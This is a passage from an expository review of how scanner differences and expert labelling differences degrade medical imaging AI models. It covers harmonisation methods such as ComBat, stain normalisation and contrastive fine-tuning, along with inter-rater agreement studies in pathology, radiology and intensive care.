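| CT, throat | Toshiba | 0.725 | 0.738 | +0.013 |
| MRI, prostate | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 | −0.286 |
| MRI, prostate | Other than Siemens | 0.692 | 0.657 | −0.035 |
| MRI, breast | GE | 0.836 | 0.764 | −0.072 |
| MRI, breast | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 | +0.005 |
| X-ray, chest | Manufacturer "3" | 0.898 | 0.880 | −0.018 |
| X-ray, chest | Manufacturer "5" | 0.917 | 0.801 | −0.116 |

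The mean change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues suggest that CT lost least because manufacturers and hospitals have standardised it most. That explanation fits the physics, but the order of MRI and X-ray is uncertain because the X-ray figure comes from a single Brazilian hospital and the MRI figure depends largely on one prostate model. Without that model, the mean change for MRI is −0.034, about half the loss for X-ray.

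The prostate model's 0.286 drop in AUC also overstates the harm to patients scanned on other makes. The two AUCs come from different patients, and those scanned on other makes seem to have been harder to classify, since even the model trained on such scans reached only 0.692. The Siemens-trained model scored 0.187 lower than that, which is a smaller gap, but its AUC of 0.505 is still no better than chance.

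A change of scanner manufacturer can also mean a change of hospital. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres and the lung scans from seven academic institutions, and the analysis did not separate them. If one centre used mostly Siemens machines, switching to another manufacturer's scans also changed the patients, protocols and staff. The breast scans all came from one American university, where the average loss was only 0.034. Comparisons between modalities are therefore risky, and the effect of an MRI scanner alone may be well below 0.097.

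However, Guo and colleagues had already rescaled every image to the same mean and spread of brightness, so their figures show what remained after the simplest correction. Adding random noise to the training images did not help.

Earlier work on microscope slides found much larger losses. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained networks to find dividing cells, which pathologists count when they grade breast cancer. The average F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of detections that are correct, was 0.683 on the scanner used for training. On another scanner it was 0.325 according to the abstract, although the detailed results average 0.359.

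All the tumours came from one Dutch medical centre and had the same type of stain, which rules out many differences between hospitals. But each scanner digitised a different set of 50 tumours, so differences between the tumours could explain some of the gap. The results also varied between pairs of scanners, from 0.138 to 0.574. One of the worst results, 0.190, was between two Hamamatsu scanner models, so scanners from the same manufacturer do not necessarily produce similar images.

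In *Mind the Gap*, Wilm, Fragoso and colleagues (2022) scanned the same 44 samples of canine skin cancer on five devices, so that differences between tumours would not affect the comparison. They trained a network on images from one scanner to mark the tumour and the surrounding tissue. The overlap between the network's outlines and the reference outlines ranged from 0.76 to 0.84 across the five scanners, where 1 is a perfect match. Oddly, it was lowest on the training scanner, where the network marked too little tumour. Some scanners apparently produce images in which tumours are easier to outline, so moving a model to one of them can improve its results. The test set had only nine samples, so the exact order of the scanners is unreliable.

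### The same 384 slides on five scanners

Thiringer and colleagues tested the effect of the scanner most directly. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides, each from a different patient diagnosed at one Stockholm hospital in 2015, on five devices. Two were different Grundium models, one was a Philips, and two were separate machines of the same Hamamatsu model, which served as a control. Because every device scanned the same glass slides, differences between the images could not come from the patients or the staining.

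They passed the images through 14 models without retraining them. Thirteen were pathology models, most of them foundation models, and the other was a ResNet, an older type of network trained on everyday photographs. The researchers cut each slide image into small tiles at a common resolution and averaged the tiles' embeddings to get one embedding per slide. They then compared the embeddings in five ways:

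| Measure | What it compares |
| --- | --- |
| Cosine distance | How far apart the embeddings of one slide are on two scanners |
| Nearest-neighbour match | How often the closest embedding on the second scanner belongs to the same slide |
| Mantel correlation | Whether pairs of patients who are close together on one scanner are also close on the other |
| Distance within a scanner | How widely one scanner's embeddings spread out |
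| Shared neighbours | How many of a patient's nearest neighbours are the same on all five scanners |

Most models' embeddings visibly depended on the scanner. When the same slides were scanned on the smaller Grundium and the Philips, CONCHv1.5, a model trained with both images and text, correctly matched 81.8% of them across the two scanners, while Phikon-v2, trained on images alone, matched 25.8%. Every model matched nearly all slides between the two Hamamatsu scanners. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted whether its embeddings were stable across scanners.

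Cosine distance alone would not have been enough to judge stability across scanners. The ResNet had the smallest distances of all because its embeddings barely distinguished one tumour from another. It also placed different patients close together and did poorly at matching slides.

Thiringer and colleagues next trained small classifiers on embeddings from a public American breast cancer collection and tested them on the Stockholm slides. The five tasks were to predict three routine tumour markers (ER, PR and HER2) and to grade the tumour in two ways. The researchers trained each classifier ten times on different splits of the data.

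AUC was mostly stable across the five scanners, with differences generally within the confidence intervals, although grading was consistently somewhat worse on the smaller Grundium. The classifications varied more. When the scanners were treated as five raters of the same patients, kappas ranged from about 0.4 (Phikon-v2 on HER2) to 0.85 (CONCHv1.5 on ER). High agreement is not always a good sign here, because only 8.8% of the patients were HER2-positive and a model that classifies nearly everyone as negative will give nearly the same results on every scanner.

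Calibration also shifted between scanners. For most pairs of scanners, predicted probabilities for the same slides were systematically higher on one scanner than on the other. For the two Hamamatsu scanners, the probabilities were almost identical.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a tumour is high-grade, and the hospital acts on any estimate above 0.50.

| Patient | High-grade? | Probability on scanner A | Probability on scanner B |
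| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | No | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.84 |

The ranking, and therefore the AUC, is the same on both scanners, but the hospital acts on all three high-grade tumours with scanner A and only two with scanner B. In a hospital that owns both, patient 3's treatment would depend on which scanner was used.

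A threshold of 0.40 for scanner B would solve the problem in this example. The hospital could find this threshold by scanning a set of slides on both machines and comparing the probabilities, which requires no new labels. A hospital that buys a different scanner from the one the developers used can't make this comparison unless somebody lends it a machine or sends it slides. Otherwise, it would have to check the threshold against patients whose diagnosis it already knows.

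Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, found similar instability in lung cancer. They scanned 323 specimens on six devices and used five foundation models to predict a mutation in the EGFR gene, which affects the choice of treatment. For a given specimen, the standard deviation of the model's raw output across scanners averaged 32% to 45% of the size of its mean. These percentages need some caution because the ratio becomes very large when the raw output is near zero, meaning the model is undecided.

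### Standardising protocols and colours

Hospitals can prevent some acquisition shift by agreeing on settings before they collect data. *Making data speak the same language*, AuntMinnieEurope's report on a session at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, names frameworks that help with this from the imaging biomarker alliances QIBA and EIBALL and from the American College of Radiology. It describes standardisation as the cleanest solution, but hard to apply to existing scans. The radiologist Merel Huisman said at the session that up to 7% of patients can be placed in a different risk category depending on the scanner's manufacturer.

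Sites that follow the same imaging protocol can still have different hardware. In the study by Yamashita and colleagues, six of the nine Japanese sites followed a unified protocol with the same TR, TE and flip angle. Their scanners came from two manufacturers, and their receiving coils had 12, 24 or 32 channels.

For tissue slides, developers often adjust the colours afterwards. Stain normalisation makes each image resemble a chosen reference. One of the oldest versions, by Reinhard and colleagues, matches the mean and spread of each colour channel:

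new value = (old value − image mean) × (reference spread / image spread) + reference mean

Later stain-normalisation methods, such as that of Macenko and colleagues, first estimate how much of each stain a pixel contains and then adjust each stain separately. Stain augmentation instead varies the colours of the training images at random, so that the model learns to rely less on exact shades.

Normalisation can remove information along with the stain difference. A slide full of tumour has many crowded nuclei, so it is bluer than a slide of healthy tissue even when the same laboratory stains both. Matching both to one reference makes them look more alike. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) warns of this loss of diagnostic colour and notes that colour methods do not explicitly correct for optics, resolution or compression.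 Carloni and colleagues note that developers who build on a foundation model often cannot normalise colours at all, because they receive only its embeddings and not the images.

In radiology, some groups train networks to make one manufacturer's images look like another's. According to AuntMinnieEurope, this works for two kinds of scanner but does not scale to five or ten.

### ComBat and the risk of erasing real differences

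ComBat is the best-known statistical method of harmonisation. Geneticists first developed it to combine laboratory batches, and brain researchers adopted it for measurements such as the volume of a brain region. *Mitigating site effects in covariance for machine learning in neuroimaging data* sets out the model. For one measurement y of a patient at site i, it is

y = α + xβ + γᵢ + δᵢe

Here α is the overall average, x stands for known characteristics of the patient (covariates) such as age and sex, and β is their effect. The site adds a constant γᵢ and stretches the random error e by a factor δᵢ. ComBat estimates all of these, removes the site's part and puts the rest back together:

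y_harmonised = (y − α − xβ − γᵢ) / δᵢ + α + xβ

Some sites contribute few patients, which makes the estimates of γᵢ and δᵢ uncertain. ComBat therefore pulls each site's estimates for different measurements towards one another, so that a few unusual patients have less influence.

The formula attributes to the site any difference that the covariates don't explain. Suppose the hippocampus, a brain structure that shrinks in dementia, measures 3.5 millilitres in healthy people and 2.9 in people with dementia. Hospital A scans 100 people, 80 of them healthy. Hospital B, a memory clinic, scans 100 people, 20 of them healthy, and its scanner reads 0.1 millilitres too high.

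| Millilitres | Before ComBat | After, without diagnosis as a covariate | After, with diagnosis as a covariate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy person at A | 3.50 | 3.37 | 3.55 |
| Healthy person at B | 3.60 | 3.73 | 3.55 |
| Person with dementia at A | 2.90 | 2.77 | 2.95 |
| Person with dementia at B | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2.95 |
| Average at A | 3.38 | 3.25 | 3.43 |
| Average at B | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.07 |

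If ComBat is not given the diagnosis, it makes the two hospitals' averages equal, which erases the real difference between their patients. It also increases the scanner error. The measured volumes of two healthy people with identical brains, one scanned at each hospital, differed by 0.10 millilitres before the correction and differ by 0.36 millilitres after it. If ComBat is given the diagnosis, it compares healthy people with healthy people, finds the true scanner error of 0.10 millilitres and removes it.

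But developers can enter the diagnosis only for their training data, because nobody yet knows the diagnosis of the new patients a dementia model will be used on. If A had scanned only healthy people and B only people with dementia, even a complete set of diagnoses would not help, because scanner and disease would always change together. *Site effects how-to and when*, a review of such corrections, says that nobody can assign such variation to either cause. It also argues that putting xβ back in can make later statistical tests overconfident, and that leaving it out might be safer.

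The many variants of ComBat relax some assumptions, but all keep the central one, that each site's data represent the same underlying population (*Robust-ComBat*, 2026). *ComBatLS*, a variant that also preserves differences in spread, protects only covariates that the user names in advance. *ComBAT Harmonization for diffusion MRI* (2025) notes that the standard version assumes a covariate such as age has the same effect at every site, and cites a recommended minimum of 20 people per site.

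ComBat can correct wrongly when sites differ in age, even if the user includes age in the model. In *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025) simulated 300 measurements from two sites, one with mostly younger and one with mostly older people. ComBat fits a straight line for age and extends it to ages that a site hardly sampled. When the true relation was curved, the correction overshot, and the site with the higher values ended up with the lower ones. Bridgeford and colleagues instead estimate the site effect only from people whose ages overlap across sites. If there are too few of them, the method makes no correction.

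To separate the effects of scanners from those of differences between participants, Yamashita and colleagues scanned the same nine healthy men at 12 sites, in 411 sessions altogether. Because the men were the same, differences between sites in their scans had to come from the measurement. The researchers combined these scans with those of patients and volunteers at the individual sites and estimated the two effects separately. Both were at least as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

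Subtracting only the scanner effect reduced the measurement differences by 29%, so most of the differences remained even with the best kind of data for the purpose. The data came from nine men aged 24 to 32, so they can't show whether a scanner affects images of older or sicker people in the same way.

### Fine-tuning on matched scans

Rescanning a glass slide on different scanners is much easier than sending people round the country, and pathology researchers have used these matched scans to retrain the models themselves. For a single task, Carloni and colleagues added a small network between the foundation model and the classifier. They trained it to bring together embeddings of the same specimen from different scanners and to push apart embeddings of different specimens from the same scanner. Variation in predictions between scanners fell by 8% to 69% across the five foundation models,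 and the AUC rose slightly for each. Training on more types of scanner helped, up to about five, but adding a second Leica model to the first improved results little.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) adjusted ten foundation models directly, so that developers can reuse them for any task. The models' average score rose from 0.72 to 0.87 on an index of how strongly an embedding's nearest neighbours match it by tissue type rather than by hospital.

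Their clearest example uses lymph-node images from five Dutch hospitals, some showing breast cancer that had spread. The researchers grouped the images' Phikon-v2 embeddings with an algorithm that was given neither the hospital nor the diagnosis. They then compared the groups with the true hospitals and diagnoses using the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| | Match with hospital | Match with presence of tumour |
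| --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.01 | 0.67 |

None of the five hospitals had supplied data for the fine-tuning, so the improvement carried over to new sites. Before fine-tuning, images from the three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed one cluster in a two-dimensional plot of the embedding, while the other two hospitals, each with a different scanner model, formed separate clusters. This suggests that the apparent difference between hospitals was mostly a difference between scanners, although the plot shows only part of the embedding.

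Filiot and colleagues report a 43% improvement in overall performance on three collections of tasks, measured by the models' ranks. The underlying scores improved much less. On tasks such as predicting mutations and survival, for example, the average rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100. That is still a good result, since making a model insensitive to scanner differences could easily have made it worse at everything else.

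The preprint does not explain how the fine-tuning works. In November 2026, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* described SPECTRA, a fine-tuning method with published code. It relies on a public dataset in which one laboratory stained neighbouring sections of 46 human tissue types in 13 ways and scanned each on seven devices, giving 91 versions of the same 16,278 small tiles.

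Each training step takes two of these versions and 900 locations. For every tile in one version, the model has to pick out the tile from the same location among all 900 in the other. Leaving aside a reweighting of similar tissues, the loss for one tile is

loss = −log( e^(s_match/0.07) / Σ e^(s/0.07) )

where s is the similarity between the tile's embedding and a candidate's, and the sum runs over all 900 candidates. The loss is small only if the right tile is clearly more similar than the others. All the candidates share one stain and one scanner, so recognising those doesn't help the model find the match. The method changes the model through small added layers with fewer than 5% as many parameters as the original.

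SPECTRA improved the hospital index for all seven models tested. On combinations that included scanners or stains absent from training, the models found the right tile among 256 candidates far more often:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same stain, different scanner | 75% to 98% | 99% or more |
| Same scanner, different stain | 56% to 83% | 88% to 93% |

The average AUC over 38 classification tasks on other data rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038, but calibration got worse for four of the seven. On one set of tissue images from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large American collection, classification performance fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by about 5 points on average. The models may have lost a shortcut, because the hospital an image came from can indicate the type of cancer in that collection, or they may have lost real biological information. The experiments can't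 distinguish between these explanations.

Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, correct a foundation model's embeddings one slide at a time without changing the model. To correct a region of interest, their method compares other regions of the same slide with similar tissue from a reference scanner, estimates how far the current scanner has shifted the embeddings, and subtracts that shift. The method learns from matched scans but needs only one scan of a new slide.

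In Hou and Huang's tests with two models and five scanners, a correction based on comparison regions reduced the distance between embeddings of the same tissue by 16.3% to 38.5%. Most of this reduction did not depend on the slide, since more than nine-tenths of it remained when the comparison regions came from a different slide on the same scanner. A simpler correction that used one formula for all slides did better for one of the two models. Hou and Huang did not test whether either correction improves diagnosis on real slides.

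### What remains uncorrected

Staining is still harder to correct than scanning. Part of the remaining gap in SPECTRA's results may be an artefact. The researchers couldn't stain one section in 13 ways, so they used neighbouring sections, which don't contain exactly the same cells and can't always be matched perfectly. Training on such pairs could also teach a model to ignore small but real differences. All the training slides came from one institution. Section thickness has been studied much less than stain or scanner.

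The threshold problem that Thiringer and colleagues found also remains unsolved. Filiot and colleagues measured how embeddings group together and how well models perform on standard tasks, and SPECTRA's tests were similar. Neither study tested whether a fixed threshold now gives the same patient the same result on two scanners, and other findings give some reason to doubt that it does. When Wilm and colleagues brought the embeddings of their canine tumours closer together across scanners, the outlines improved only slightly. In Aubreville's study, how easily a network could tell two scanners apart barely correlated with how well the model found dividing cells (0.039). Carloni and colleagues did measure predictions, and after their correction the variation between scanners was still 12% to 41% of the average output.

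No correction can restore detail that a device never recorded. One of the Japanese sites took brain scans with 4-millimetre slices, and another used 3.2-millimetre slices. Software can resample both sets to the same grid, but it can't recover structures that the thicker slices blurred. Developers can blur the sharper scans to match, but this discards information about those patients.

Most of the methods also need data from the new site. ComBat needs data from a few dozen patients, and setting a threshold for each scanner requires matched scans or known diagnoses. A hospital that replaces a scanner has none of this data for the new machine when it switches over, unless it has run both machines in parallel for a while.

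## How experts label the data

Annotation shift can occur even between hospitals with identical scanners, and how much harm it does depends on why their experts disagree.

### Slips, habits and rules

Some disagreements are random slips, as when a tired radiologist overlooks a tumour they would have marked an hour earlier. Others come from stable habits, such as always drawing tumour outlines a little wider than a colleague does. Written rules can also differ between institutions, like the 6 mm and 8 mm cut-offs for lung nodules.

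Random slips mostly add noise. Suppose an image indicates disease with probability p, and slips reverse 10% of all labels regardless of the image. The probability of a positive label is then

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8 × p

If experts mislabel a random 10% of cases, the chance that a case is labelled positive still rises with the chance that it is positive, and both pass 0.5 at the same point. With enough data, a model trained on these labels will therefore rank patients correctly and make the same yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 0.5 as one trained on perfect labels, though its probabilities will all lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Errors do more harm when they are mostly in one direction. If radiologists often miss faint tumours but rarely mark a tumour that isn't there, the model will underestimate the risk in faint cases.

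Labeling habits and rules do not cancel out with more data, because the model learns them along with the disease. *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training* (2019) compares identical networks trained on outlines of brain bleeds from different sources. Bleed volumes calculated from the networks' outputs differed more, and more consistently, than those calculated from the training outlines. Training probably averaged out the annotators' random errors but kept their habits. Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Generalization*, cite other work suggesting that random errors are easier to deal with than consistent biases.

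### A difference of one grade

Suppose severity is spread evenly over grades 1 to 10. Hospital A labels grade 6 and above as diseased, and hospital B labels grade 7 and above. Each hospital has a model that reproduces its own rule perfectly, and the hospitals exchange models.

| | A's model at B | B's model at A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with local labels | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 80% |
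| Specificity | 83% | 100% |
| False alarms | 1 in 5 alarms | None |

The rules conflict only at grade 6, so they agree on 90% of patients. But A's model raises an alarm for grades 6 to 10, and by B's rule one in five of those alarms is false. The harm depends on how many patients are borderline. If 30% had grade 6, agreement would fall to 70%.

AUC can hide the fault completely. If A's model outputs the severity grade, its AUC at B is 1, because every patient B calls diseased has a higher grade than every patient B calls healthy. B can correct the fault just by raising the threshold from 6 to 7. If the model outputs only yes or no, B can't make that correction, and the AUC is 0.917 because the model gives healthy patients with grade 6 the same output as diseased patients.

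The errors in the table go in opposite directions, with A's model raising false alarms at B and B's model missing patients at A. In a master's thesis, *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, Ianatchkova (2026) tested whether this reversal can reveal annotation shift. Ianatchkova labelled one set of hip X-rays twice, using their osteoarthritis grades, once counting grade 2 and above as positive and once grade 1 and above. Ianatchkova then trained a network on each set of labels, tested it on the other, and measured the share of predictions that were too high minus the share that were too low.

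The reversal was clear in simulated data but weaker with the X-rays, where the values were −0.02 for the network trained on the stricter rule and 0.18 for the other network. When the first network was tested on labels made with its own rule, the value was 0.12. Ianatchkova created the difference in rules artificially, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work between real hospitals, where scanners and patients differ too. In the simulations, a change in how the disease appeared in the data produced a partly similar pattern.

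### Eleven consultants in intensive care

Experts at a single hospital can disagree enough to produce very different models. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants in Glasgow, who had each graded the same 60 hourly patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record gave the patient's doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, the oxygen concentration they were breathing, their blood oxygen saturation, blood pressure and heart rate. The consultants' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.383.

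The researchers trained a separate classifier on each consultant's labels, using random forests, which combine many decision trees. They then applied all 11 classifiers to 2,600 records from an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Half of these came from the last hour before a patient left the unit alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died.

Pairs of classifiers had an average kappa of only 0.255, with a range of −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was somewhat better on dying patients (Fleiss' kappa 0.267) than on those about to leave (0.174). Other kinds of classifier gave similar results. When the researchers combined predictions from the last five hours, agreement on dying patients rose to 0.579 or 0.326, depending on the cut-offs.

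Two of the consultants illustrate how a habit carries over to another country:

| | Consultant 2 | Consultant 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of grade C in the Glasgow labels | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| Share of grade E in the Glasgow labels | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Share of grade C in the classifier's Bern predictions | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Share of grade E in the classifier's Bern predictions | 11.2% | 1.5% |

Both consultants' labels were among the easiest to reproduce in cross-validation, where a classifier predicts labels held out of its training. Yet the two consultants' classifiers agreed with a kappa of just 0.27. This suggests that each consultant applied a fairly consistent rule, but that the two rules differed.

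Some of the disagreement between classifiers probably comes from the tiny training sets. Consultant 8 gave grade E to only one of 60 records, so the classifier trained on those labels had one example of that grade. Two classifiers trained on different samples of the same consultant's labels would also disagree to some extent, but the study does not include that comparison.

The classifiers' accuracy in Bern is harder to interpret than their agreement. The Bern data had no severity grades, so the researchers counted A as the right answer for patients about to leave and E for those about to die. By this standard, consultant 1's classifier was right on 337 of 1,300 patients who left and 229 of 1,300 who died. The consultants had graded how ill patients were, not whether they would leave within the hour, so a B for a patient who then left isn't necessarily a mistake.

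### Retinas and prostates

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade it on a five-point scale from photographs of the back of the eye. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists independently graded 1,958 photographs, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

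Individually, the three specialists had found only 74.4% to 82.1% of the cases that the consensus rated moderate or worse. A majority vote found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were found only in discussion. These figures may be too high, because each specialist helped to form the consensus.

A specialist also reviewed 193 photographs on which a separate panel of three ophthalmologists had voted differently from the consensus. In 36% of them the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels. Another 20% involved artefacts, which can come from dust on the lens, and in 16% the disagreement was over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage.

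The retina specialists also used different rules for a related condition, swelling in the centre of the retina. The study's protocol required a referral if fatty deposits lay within one disc diameter of the centre (the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye), but some specialists had used two. Examining the images more carefully would not have removed that disagreement.

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the architecture of the tissue under a microscope. They assign a Gleason score, which they convert to one of five grade groups. Studies usually measure agreement between pathologists with quadratically weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement of two grades four times as heavily as a disagreement of one. Kappas weighted this way tend to be higher than unweighted ones, so they can't be compared directly with the kappas from intensive care.

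*A deep learning system for prostate cancer diagnosis and grading* reports how closely pathologists agreed on 425 biopsies. The weighted kappa was 0.89 between two specialists in urological pathology and 0.69 between two general pathologists, but only 0.50 to 0.59 between a specialist and a generalist. A hospital where generalists grade biopsies may therefore produce quite different labels from one where specialists grade them.

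The best-known public dataset for this task, PANDA, combines biopsies from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands and Karolinska Institutet in Sweden. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, describe how its labels arose:

| Biopsies | Who set the label |
| --- | --- |
| Radboud, training | Pathologists in routine practice, through their reports |
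| Karolinska, training | One specialist |
| Radboud, internal test | Three specialists, by consensus |
| Karolinska, internal test | Four specialists |
| United States, external test | Two specialists, with a third for disagreements |
| Sweden, external test | The specialist who labelled the Karolinska training set |

The expert panels, at least, seem to have graded alike, although these procedures could have produced different conventions. When European and American specialists graded each other's cases, their majority votes matched the original labels with weighted kappas of 0.939 and 0.943. The algorithms from the PANDA competition also did about equally well on the two external tests, with average kappas of 0.862 in the United States and 0.868 in Sweden. The Swedish result is weak evidence of how the algorithms would do with new labellers, because the specialist who labelled those cases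 had also labelled half of the training data, but a new panel labelled the American cases.

Models trained at only one of the PANDA hospitals do much worse at the other. Gustafsson and Rantalainen (2024), in *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution Shifts*, built a grading model on embeddings from UNI, a pathology foundation model. Its weighted kappa was 0.888 when they trained and tested it on both hospitals' biopsies together, but 0.247 when they trained it on Radboud's and tested it on Karolinska's. They attribute the drop mainly to differences in how the images look. The hospitals' labelling procedures also differ, but this is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because even the specialists and generalists in the study of 425 biopsies agreed with each other about twice as well as this model agreed with Karolinska's labels.

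### Measuring the effect of labels

To measure annotation shift directly, researchers need data in which the labelling changes but the images stay much the same. Nichyporuk and colleagues used data close to this from six clinical trials of multiple sclerosis, a disease that leaves lesions in the brain. Each trial had used about 80 scanners, and the researchers processed all the scans in the same way, so the images differed little between trials. Experts had labelled the lesions by correcting outlines drawn by software, and the software version changed between some of the trials.

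The researchers trained a network on each trial and measured the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by their combined size. A perfect match scores 1. The results for one trial, whose patients had the secondary progressive form of the disease, separate the effect of the labels from that of the disease:

| Network trained on | Dice score |
| --- | --- |
| The same trial | 0.782 |
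| Patients with the relapsing form, similar labelling | 0.776 |
| Other patients with the secondary progressive form, different labelling | 0.686 |

Training on patients with a different form of the disease hardly changed the score, while training on different labels lowered it from 0.782 to 0.686. The network may have found the lesions equally well with either set of labels and drawn their edges by a different convention, but someone who saw only the drop might well have blamed the scanners or the patients.

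In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how much of a drop in performance came from the labels and how much from the images. They used scans of 53 patients with multiple sclerosis from four centres, with outlines drawn by seven annotators. Their method estimates how well a model would do if only the labelling or only the images changed, then averages over the possible orders of the changes.

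| Change between training and test | Dice loss due to labelling | Dice loss due to images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different annotator | 7.4% (± 8.9) | 1.6% (± 7.1) |
| Different centre | 2.6% (± 5.8) | 6.5% (± 9.1) |

In both experiments, the larger loss occurs where expected, which is encouraging for the method. However, the spreads are larger than the averages, so the averages don't reliably predict the loss for any particular pair of annotators or hospitals. The smaller losses also show that the method or the dataset doesn't fully separate the two causes.

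### Labels from reports, codes, biopsies and outcomes

Developers can seldom pay experts to reread and label hundreds of thousands of images, so they take labels from existing records. Each kind of record differs between sites in its own way.

| Source | What it records | What can differ between sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiology report | What the radiologist chose to mention | Reporting customs, language, extraction software |
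| Billing code | A condition recorded for payment | Payment rules, coding staff, edition of the codes |
| Biopsy | A pathologist's judgement of tissue | Who has a biopsy, how the pathologist grades it |
| Outcome | A later event, such as death | Treatment, length and completeness of follow-up |

Most large public collections of chest X-rays use software to extract labels from reports. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such labels are good enough for training but limit a model's reliability when it is judged against a consensus of radiologists.

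*On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) reports how well the original labels in a large US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection matched new labels that other teams gave some of the images. For pneumonia, the F1 between the two sets was as low as 0.10. Cohen and colleagues suspect that radiologists' differences of opinion and what they consider worth reporting are to blame, more than the software that extracts labels from their reports, because two extraction programs disagreed on at most 2.6% of labels for any finding in another collection. But two programs can agree because they make the same mistakes. When a radiologist read some of that collection's reports, the F1 between the radiologist's labels and the extracted ones was as low as 0.462 for one finding.

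Cohen and colleagues trained models on four large image collections and tested them on others. The models still recognized enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs well, but did badly on pneumonia and "infiltration", a loosely defined shadow on the lung. They conclude that the labels, not the images, cause most of the trouble, because a change in the images should have affected all the findings. This argument supports their conclusion but doesn't settle it, because an enlarged heart is a big, simple shape that would be easier to recognize on a different scanner than a faint shadow would.

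*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) notes that no public collection from several institutions uses one labelling procedure throughout, so it compares several models on the same images and labels. If one model fails where another succeeds, the labels can't fully explain the failure, but the comparison doesn't show how much they contribute.

Pathologists can interpret the same biopsy differently, even though biopsies are often treated as definitive and provide evidence that isn't in the radiologist's image. The prostate results show how much these interpretations can vary, and Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.34 among pathologists diagnosing certain breast lesions. A biopsy shows whether cancer is present more reliably than it shows the exact grade, especially if the laboratory adds a chemical test for tumour cells, as it did for PANDA's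 American biopsies.

Outcomes such as death require the least interpretation. Discharge from intensive care requires more, because staff decide when it happens. Even when the outcome is well defined, a model's inputs can depend on expert judgement. In *Predicting seizure outcome after epilepsy surgery*, Eriksson, Ripart and colleagues (2023) tested a published model on children treated at a London hospital. The model predicts whether a child will be free of seizures a year after surgery. Its AUC was 0.73 to 0.74 on the original patients and 0.62 in London, although the two groups of children had very similar recorded characteristics.

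Eriksson and colleagues suspect overfitting, but also note that experts had supplied many of the inputs, including the diagnosis from the brain scan. The two sites may have given the same diagnosis to subtly different patients. The researchers did not have both teams label the same children, which would have tested this.

### Combining several experts

A majority vote works well against independent slips. If three readers are each right on 80% of cases and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right on

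0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%

Having several readers vote on a label can't correct a convention they all share. Three readers at hospital A would all call grade 6 diseased, and their unanimous vote would still conflict with hospital B's rule. Voting also fails on cases that most readers find hard, such as the retinal photographs with tiny microaneurysms.

Adjudication, in which experts discuss their disagreements, can reveal signs that most of them missed. It can also produce a better test set. When Krause and colleagues used higher-resolution images in their retinopathy model, the AUC for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against adjudicated grades but barely improved against majority votes, so the less accurate labels had hidden a real improvement. The team needed adjudicated grades for only 3,737 images to tune the model, and the other 1.6 million training images kept their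 unadjudicated labels.

But discussion can also create a new convention. The retina specialists agreed on more precise definitions of the grades through discussion, and said afterwards that they had been more exact than doctors usually are in practice. The grades from a model tuned to theirs may therefore differ from an ordinary clinic's even when the model is right by the panel's definitions.

Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical alternative in 1979. Their method estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing any true labels. For a yes-or-no diagnosis it works as follows:

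1. Give each case a starting probability of disease, equal to the share of raters who called it diseased.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct, and estimate how common the disease is and how sensitive and specific each rater is.
3. Use Bayes' rule to recalculate each case's probability, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

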